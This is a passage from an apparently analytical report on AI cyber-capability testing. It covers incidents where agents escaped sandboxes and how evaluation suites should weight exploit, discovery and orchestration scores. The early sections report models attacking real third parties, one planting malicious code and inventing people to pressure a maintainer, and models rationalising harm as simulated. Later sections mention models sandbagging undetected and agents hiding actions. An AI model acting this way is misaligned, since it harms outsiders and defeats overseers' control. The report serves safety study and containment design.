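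The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found four incidents in its own records, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, so none of the models had to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

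| Model | Harm to outsiders | How the model treated the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems installed its malicious software package, and it entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed the test covered it |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped after concluding that they were real |
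| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Went ahead after it was unable to abandon the task |

Anthropic at first described three of these as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of that defence. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

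The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of Sol's 35 runs.

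In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the models could download tools, so no sandbox failed. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the model's behavior, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

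### Which skill did the models need?

To harm outsiders, a model has to leave the test and then keep working in systems it knows nothing about. Leaving OpenAI's sandboxes took discovery and exploit development, since the agents had to find and use unknown flaws, but leaving the Anthropic and AISI tests took no skill. In all the incidents, the models needed orchestration once they were outside. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 kept trying new approaches when earlier ones failed.

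Orchestration therefore explains more of the harm so far, partly because the isolation was so poor. If the connection is properly closed, a model that is good at running attacks can't harm anyone unless it can also break out of its sandbox. The skill to watch is then finding and exploiting flaws in the software that contains the model. Ordinary criminals can usually avoid that work by using a stolen password or an old exploit, so discovery matters more for a testing gate than for a release gate.

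The incidents also took less skill than the existing rules were designed for. OpenAI's testing gate applied only at the Critical level, which the company had not assigned to any model by July 2026, so it could not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. The Opus 4.6 incident happened half a year earlier and involved an early version of a model that completed, on average, only half the steps in The Last Ones.

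### Skill and tendency are different things

Most models that could leave a test don't try. To leave, a model also needs a tendency to pursue off-limits targets when it has the chance. The clearest evidence that this tendency differs from skill comes from changing a model's instructions or setup without changing the model. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions.

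Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. OpenAI turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into honeypot tests, which give a model a tempting chance to cheat. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the off-limits targets in 56% of the tests. Astra is a much better hacker, but it did so in none of them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In Anthropic's recreation of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

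AISI's simulations suggested that Astra was not safe to test, although the honeypot result alone would have implied that it was. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the model had a hacking task and could also reach simulated open-source projects outside that task. Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of tests.

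Differences in measurement and instructions could help reconcile the two results. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher on AISI's measure even if it attempted attacks no more often. When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra may be good at obeying explicit limits but bad at inferring unstated ones. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

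OpenAI also based its honeypots on the Hugging Face incident while it was working to prevent a repeat, so Astra's perfect result may not carry over to other situations. A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as 3%. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce four or five attempts if a developer ran all of ExploitGym's tasks five times.

### Did the models think it was a game?

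Astra may have recognised AISI's simulation and attacked because it expected no real harm. AISI's test could not rule this out, and the same doubt applies to good behaviour in tests. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in reruns of AISI's incident. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

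The excuse that the targets seemed simulated is weaker for Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its arguments that the people were simulated were often invalid. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model writes that nothing is real. That seems right, since both Mythos 5 and the internal research model in Anthropic's incidents wrote this while attacking real systems.

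The behaviour also appears outside hacking tests. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping sandboxes or hiding what they had done. METR published the incidents in May 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

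OpenAI then redesigned its isolation so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It now monitors all training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, a much lower threshold than Critical. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. A new model must also pass behavioural tests before employees can use it.

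By October, OpenAI had moved training and testing of its leading models offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. Those models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses than for a model to find them unobserved, but the results show how hard it is to build a secure sandbox.

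AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and revised how it designs them. Testers now have to justify giving a model internet access, and extra checks should catch tasks that have no permitted solution.

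Other governments are giving similar advice. Australian guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organisations not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards, and recommends practising emergency shutdowns.

### Does stricter containment hide what a model can do?

Real attackers can look things up on the internet, as the agents in the Taiwan attack did, but a model in an offline test can't. The model may therefore perform worse in the test than it would in a criminal's hands, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. An artificial environment may also make the model more likely to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

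That is a serious drawback, because an underestimate at release could affect far more people than the incidents described here. But testers can recover much of the realism by copying useful tools and websites into the sealed environment. They could also test an older, weaker model both offline and with closely watched internet access, and use the difference in scores to estimate how much offline testing understates skill. The estimate would be rough, since a stronger model might make better use of the internet. Zero Energy was a simulation and still produced very informative results, so a demanding test doesn't need real targets.

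Delay and the use of computing power are easier to accept than harm to outside companies. A developer can make up a few weeks' delay, but the companies whose data the models took or deleted never agreed to take part in the testing.

### What a testing gate should depend on

How a model is tested should depend mainly on how likely it is to break out of its planned test environment. That means estimating its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, particularly in sandbox software and in any service the sandbox can reach. Its ability to run a whole attack should count too, because that determines how much damage it could do if the isolation fails. Basic isolation takes little effort and should apply to every cyber test, whoever runs it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, and it now sets security requirements for partners that test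 unreleased models without safeguards.

A model that often attacks off-limits targets needs stronger isolation than its skill alone would suggest. A good record should not loosen containment, because good behavior can depend on a sentence in the instructions. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. AISI (2026) likewise holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

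The gate also has to apply before anyone measures the skill. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards its models needed, and the agents broke out during that test, so a gate based on the score would have applied only after the intrusion. Even the start of testing is too late, because the first improvised messages and the first forbidden internet access came during training in May. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development.

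A developer therefore has to act on a forecast. The safest starting assumption is that a new model is at least as skilled as the best one the developer has already tested, plus a generous margin, because skill can jump sharply from one model to the next, as it did between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy. The first tests should be small and run in a sealed environment with nothing valuable within reach. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for safely measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes. If a model does poorly on such tests, the developer can consider relaxing the controls.

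Even then, a low score may be misleading. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. Before loosening the isolation, a developer should have evidence that the model performed as well as it could, such as better results after extra training on similar tasks or consistent scores across tests that look quite different.

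## How should an evaluation suite weight the components?

A developer that trusts its test results still has to combine them into one decision about a model. A formula sometimes sets the weights, but more often the choice of tests does. For example, a suite with forty exploit tasks and two cyber ranges favours exploit development even if nobody intended that. Weights should reflect how attacks happen and what they cost, and researchers at Google DeepMind and at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have tried to make that connection.

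### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking what a basket of typical attacks would cost an attacker using a given model. They compare this to measuring inflation, where a statistics office tracks the price of a basket of typical goods.

The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's records of breaches. From these they chose seven kinds of attack that were common, serious and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

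Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts assessed what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion, without AI. For each phase, the experts estimated how many working days a median Google security expert would need, plus other expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

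| Phase | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization means preparing the exploit or malicious program before sending it to the victim. By these figures, a model that made weaponization ten times cheaper would cut the cost of an average attack by about 32%, compared with 17% for the same improvement in reconnaissance.

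The 36% weight for weaponization covers writing malware as well as developing exploits. Discovery has no phase of its own, so the experts presumably counted it under reconnaissance or weaponization.

These shares seem to conflict with the cost model, in which most criminals' main expense is the labour of working through each network, because the experts priced each attack only once. They therefore counted the full fixed cost of preparing it, which a gang would spread over many victims. Thirteen famous disasters are also a poor sample of ordinary crime, and a single case can change the weights. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last phase, actions on objectives, falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

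To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of them. It solved 4 of the 8 easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, plus 2 that only checked whether it could follow instructions. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of an idea that had failed.

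Models' strengths and weaknesses have reversed since those results. In early 2025, Gemini did best at evading detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with 6%. By September 2026, Astra had a perfect average on Irregular's exploitation challenges and only 52% on evasion. The two sets of challenges probably differ, so the size of the change means little. But a developer that had concentrated on evasion because AI was good at it in 2025 would have focused on the wrong skill. For the strongest models, Irregular now relies more on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, which are harder and closer to real attacks.

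The final stage of the method was a "cost differential score", which would show how much a model could change the economics of attacks. The published results consist of success rates and a heat map of potential savings, so most of that stage remained a plan. Success rates are difficult to convert into savings because a model that solves half the challenges doesn't halve an attacker's work if somebody has to check everything it does.

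### From test scores to expected losses

SaferAI's researchers tried to estimate the losses themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one,

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

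This is the earlier formula, H = A × P × L, with the number of attempts split into how many attackers there are and how often each one attacks.

An attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each necessary step. Experts estimate each chance assuming the attacker has passed the step before, so the calculation doesn't treat the steps as independent.

Some steps offer a choice of methods. If either of two independent methods is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting through is

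P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The same improvement helps an attacker more at a step they can't avoid than at one they can get around. Suppose criminals get into a hospital's network with an exploit 30% of the time and with a stolen password 40% of the time. Together, the two methods get them in 58% of the time. If they then reach the patient records in half of those cases, the whole attack succeeds 29% of the time. A model that raised the exploit's success rate by 30 points, to 60%, would raise the whole attack's success rate to 38%. A model that instead raised the success rate for reaching the records by 30 points, to 80%, would raise it to 46%.

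To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The hardest task a model can solve determines its level. Experts gave a range for how each part of the formula would change if attackers had an AI at that level. A simulation then drew repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

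The results can also serve as weights. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, losses would rise eightfold, or three doublings. The chance of success would account for two of those doublings and so get two thirds of the weight. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase this way. None of the four factors was consistently the most important, and the same factor could be crucial in one kind of attack and irrelevant in another. That is a good reason not to use a single set of weights for all attackers.

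They also found that attempts per attacker were never the largest source of added risk, partly because attackers risked arrest and lacked infrastructure. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the lone activist of 2026 suggest this was an underestimate, since AI seems to have let both attack far more organisations than they otherwise could have.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

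When people and the AI answered the same questions, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so people's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and about AI more capable than any they had seen. People whose answers are far from everyone else's should presumably be less sure of them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the others', and found an average correlation of only 0.38. For one expert it was 0.08, so their stated confidence was almost unrelated to how unusual their answers were.

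Some results look like side effects of the method. By these estimates, the best AI of 2025 reduced the risk from elite espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The imaginary experts argued that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the estimated average loss even where they expected little change.

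*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an earlier and much simpler pilot. Experts put the chance of success at 25% without AI, 30 to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. That last range is wide even though it covers a single number, and if nothing else changed, harm would increase by 60% to 160%.

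Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but their method is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Jackson and colleagues, who recommend the same kind of probability network, want quantitative thresholds so that developers can tell when they are getting close. The tests need replacing for that purpose, because the highest level in SaferAI's model is an AI that solves everything in both benchmarks, and today's best AIs are almost certainly near that level. SaferAI's model could therefore hardly distinguish Sol from Astra.

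### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, keeps two scores separate in its Cyber Weapon Index, which Sanabria describes. The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in finished programs without seeing the source code. The easy version hides flaws in a small amount of code, while the hard version uses a much larger program with no planted flaws. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets in an attack to gain administrative control of a Windows network.

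Separate scores let a developer see whether a model is improving at discovery, at whole attacks or at both. But the index has no separate score for exploit development. A model that found many flaws but failed the network attack might be bad at writing exploits or bad at planning, and the two scores wouldn't show which.

When Booz Allen first published the index, only Mythos reliably completed the network attack. Less than a week later, Astra did too. Three other models completed it occasionally, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. The index's creators expect every model to get top marks on both parts within six months, after which the index would no longer help set a release threshold for new models.

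Sanabria's main complaint is that Booz Allen doesn't report costs, since even a cost of tens of thousands of dollars might deter attackers. The criticism is fair, but cost probably offers little protection. According to AISI, a long run on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although those models usually stalled partway. Sanabria also assumes that the network had no defenders or security controls. If so, the index has the same weakness as most cyber ranges.

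### Four ways to combine scores

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It is simple and uses all the evidence, but a high score on one skill can make up for a low score on another, even when an attack needs both. A model that found every flaw in Parcel but could never exploit one might get a middling score, which could lead to no restrictions or too many.

Judging a model by its weakest component avoids that problem. If an attack needs every skill and the model works alone, its weakest skill limits how far it gets. But this rule is too lenient when a person can do the difficult step, or when the attacker can skip that step by using a stolen password.

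A stricter rule restricts a model as soon as any one component reaches its threshold. It gives the earliest warning and suits a world where criminal groups specialise, but it restricts the most models. OpenAI's Critical level combines these two rules, because either branch is enough to reach it but the exploit branch requires two components together.

The remaining option is to estimate how much a model reduces the cost of an attack for each type of attacker. For example, a rule could apply when a model at least halves costs for any of the three invented attackers in the cost model. Making discovery ten times cheaper cuts the spy agency's costs by 45%, and making exploit development ten times cheaper cuts them by 27%, so neither triggers the rule. A model that does both cuts the agency's costs by 72% and triggers the rule, even though the gang with a public flaw saves only about 3%. A model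 that makes labour ten times cheaper also triggers it, because it cuts that gang's costs by 87%.

This is the best of the four in principle, because it reflects the choices attackers face. It accounts for which skills work together without fixing the weights in advance. But a lower cost to attackers doesn't measure harm, so somebody still has to estimate how many attackers of each type there are and how much damage they do. The Frontier Model Forum lists a version of this problem as an open question. Developers have no agreed way to compare helping thousands of novices a little with helping one group carry out a huge attack.

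### The rules applied to Sol and Astra

Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of rule matters. In this example, FrontierCyber, which uses real products without planted flaws, represents both discovery and exploit development. CyScenarioBench, which uses long attack scenarios, represents orchestration, and evasion has its own score.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Above 50%? |
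| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | Neither |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | Astra |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | Both |
| Average with equal weights | 31% | 50% | Neither, though Astra misses by 0.3 points |
| Lowest score | 15% | 38% | Neither |
| Highest score | 51% | 59% | Both |

A rule that restricts a model if any score is above 50% restricts both Astra and Sol, while one that requires every score to be above 50% restricts neither. Letting Astra through is hard to defend, given that OpenAI rated it Critical. Restricting Sol because of its 51% for evasion is almost as hard to defend, since evasion does no harm without an attack to conceal.

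Astra's weighted average is so close to the threshold that the choice of weights determines whether it falls above or below. With 60% of the weight on CyScenarioBench, 25% on FrontierCyber and 15% on evasion, Astra scores 53%. Swapping the first two weights lowers its score to 45%.

The bigger problem is that the three scales are not comparable. FrontierCyber's figure is the share of challenges a model solved, while the other two are average success rates. The tests also differ in difficulty, so 50% on one doesn't mean the same skill or danger as 50% on another. Adding ten easy scenarios to CyScenarioBench would raise both models' scores without making either model more dangerous. The example shows how the rules behave, but its averages are not a sound basis for judging the models.

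Testers can put different tests on a common scale. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. On the report's scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

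In Irregular's results, Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber and 3.9 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench. By this measure the two improvements were similar in size, although one was 23 percentage points and the other 32. The odds hardly changed on evasion, and this is the main objection to combining all the scores into one number, because a single measure of ability works well only if the skills improve together.

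Irregular's results aren't enough to determine what the cost rule would decide. Irregular reports that Astra's successful FrontierCyber runs would be substantially cheaper than Sol's at the same price per token, but applying the rule also requires the cost in dollars and the cost of doing the same work without the model.

### Saturated tests, memorised answers and human help

The example left out Irregular's tests of network attacks and exploitation because both models scored close to the maximum. Including them would raise Sol's average from 31% to 54% and Astra's from 50% to 70%, which would put both models over the threshold.

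An evaluation suite needs a rule for retiring tests. Once new models saturate a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, but their mastery of the skill still matters. If retiring a test removed it from the average, a developer could bring a model's score back below the threshold for restrictions by dropping tests the model had passed. It would be safer to record the skill as mastered, keep any restrictions that follow, and add a harder test to measure further progress.

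Memorised answers can instead make a model look more skilled than it is. This is especially a problem for methods like SaferAI's, which set a model's level by the hardest task it solves, because one remembered solution to a difficult task could move a model to the top of the scale. Private challenges help, as do fresh flaws like the ones OpenAI used to check Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. Old public tests are still good for tracking trends, but they should have little weight in a decision.

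Human help affects the weakest-component rule most, because an attacker can supply what the model lacks. If a criminal gives the model a nurse's password, the model no longer has to find or exploit a flaw to get in, so its FrontierCyber score may not matter. Without that score, Sol's lowest is 27%, but Astra's is 52%, which is now above the line. Testers could measure this effect directly by giving the model one missing piece at a time, such as a working exploit or a valid login, and recording how much further it gets. If one easily obtained piece makes a large difference, the model is more dangerous than its lowest score suggests.

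### How long does a gate buy?

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most attackers only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two ends of the newer estimate come from different kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A gate on orchestration may therefore last longer than one on isolated skills, although AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

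Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a model's apparent cyber skill depends on the measure. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its 10 runs.

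Kimi K3 would have passed a release test that flags only models able to develop a full exploit, but not one that flags any model able to complete a single network attack. UK AISI and CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. They based their figure for its overall ability on ExploitBench alone, so the figure gave no weight to the network attack, on which the model had done relatively well.

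No model had finished The Last Ones before April. Less than four months later, a model that could occasionally finish it was about to become freely downloadable. Downloadable models take longer to match the leading models' reliability, but an attacker with many targets doesn't need much reliability.

Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model still did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's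 weights in November.

Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking without these measures, but it still caught up at the usual speed. This fits AISI's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress. If the same lag applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Astra's jump on Zero Energy may take longer to copy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress makes it risky to count on that.

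Four to seven months is long enough for one 90-day disclosure period, or two at the upper end, but not for fixing everything a strong model can find, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows. The time is probably most useful against new flaws, because defenders with early access can find and patch some of them before attackers get a comparable model. It helps less against orchestration, since a clinic with a badly protected network is unlikely to rebuild it within half a year. A short delay may therefore do little about orchestration, the component that best predicts ordinary harm, unless defenders use the time for cheap improvements such as protecting logins.

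### Different weights for different decisions

Tests for general release should focus on what a large number of anonymous users could do with the model. Orchestration deserves the most weight because it covers the work that limits most criminals. A developer that needs numerical weights might start with 50% for orchestration, 40% for finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary business software, and 10% for discovery alone. These weights are a judgement based on evidence about costs and real attacks, not the result of a statistical analysis. The developer should also set a separate limit for extreme results, such as reliable zero-day exploits for major browsers, because an average could hide them.

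A company that vets its users has less reason to fear mass crime and more reason to fear a stolen account, a dishonest employee or a front for an intelligence agency. People misusing vetted access would want what they can't easily get elsewhere, particularly new exploits for important systems, so the combined skill of finding and exploiting flaws might deserve 60 or 70% of the weight. Discovery alone should still count for little, because finding flaws is one of the main things vetted defenders need the model for.

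Each safeguard applies to a particular function, so a total score isn't necessary. A developer should test each function with the safeguard on and measure how much the model still helps. OpenAI's tests of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue access showed how large the difference can be.

The developer also has to consider whether attackers can get the missing help from another model. If Astra refuses to write an exploit but an open-weight model can write it, a criminal can use both. In July, blocking full exploits for hardened software was more useful than blocking routine network work, because Kimi K3 could do a good deal of the network work but produced no full exploits. Developers should repeat that comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, because a safeguard still inconveniences defenders even when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

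### What data would it take to fit the weights?

Ideally, researchers would set the weights by comparing many models' scores with the harm that followed, but that is a long way off. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish very little, mainly about their successes, and that victims can report only the attacks they notice. The formula depends on how often each step of an attack fails, but figures on this are rare.

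Incident-response companies could provide some of the missing evidence. They often reconstruct attacks in detail, so they could estimate the hours attackers spent on each step and record where failed intrusions stopped, separately for gangs and states. These data, combined with counts of each attacker's victims before and after it adopted AI, would show whether a model removed a bottleneck or only sped up a step that already took little time.

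Controlled trials could supply the other half by measuring how much time a model saves people of different skill levels on each step. The trials should use several budgets and networks with active defenders. Evaluators could then estimate, with a margin of error, how many hours or dollars a ten-point improvement on a benchmark is worth.

Even with better records, restrictions on release would distort the results. A developer that restricts its most dangerous models will see little harm from them, and an analyst using a simple statistical fit might conclude that those models' skills don't matter. The lack of recorded misuse of Mythos may be an example. Developers could partly correct for this by counting the attempts they block, sorted by component and by how far the user had already got without help. They already have much of that information, but outsiders can't use it to set weights unless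 the companies publish it in a common format.
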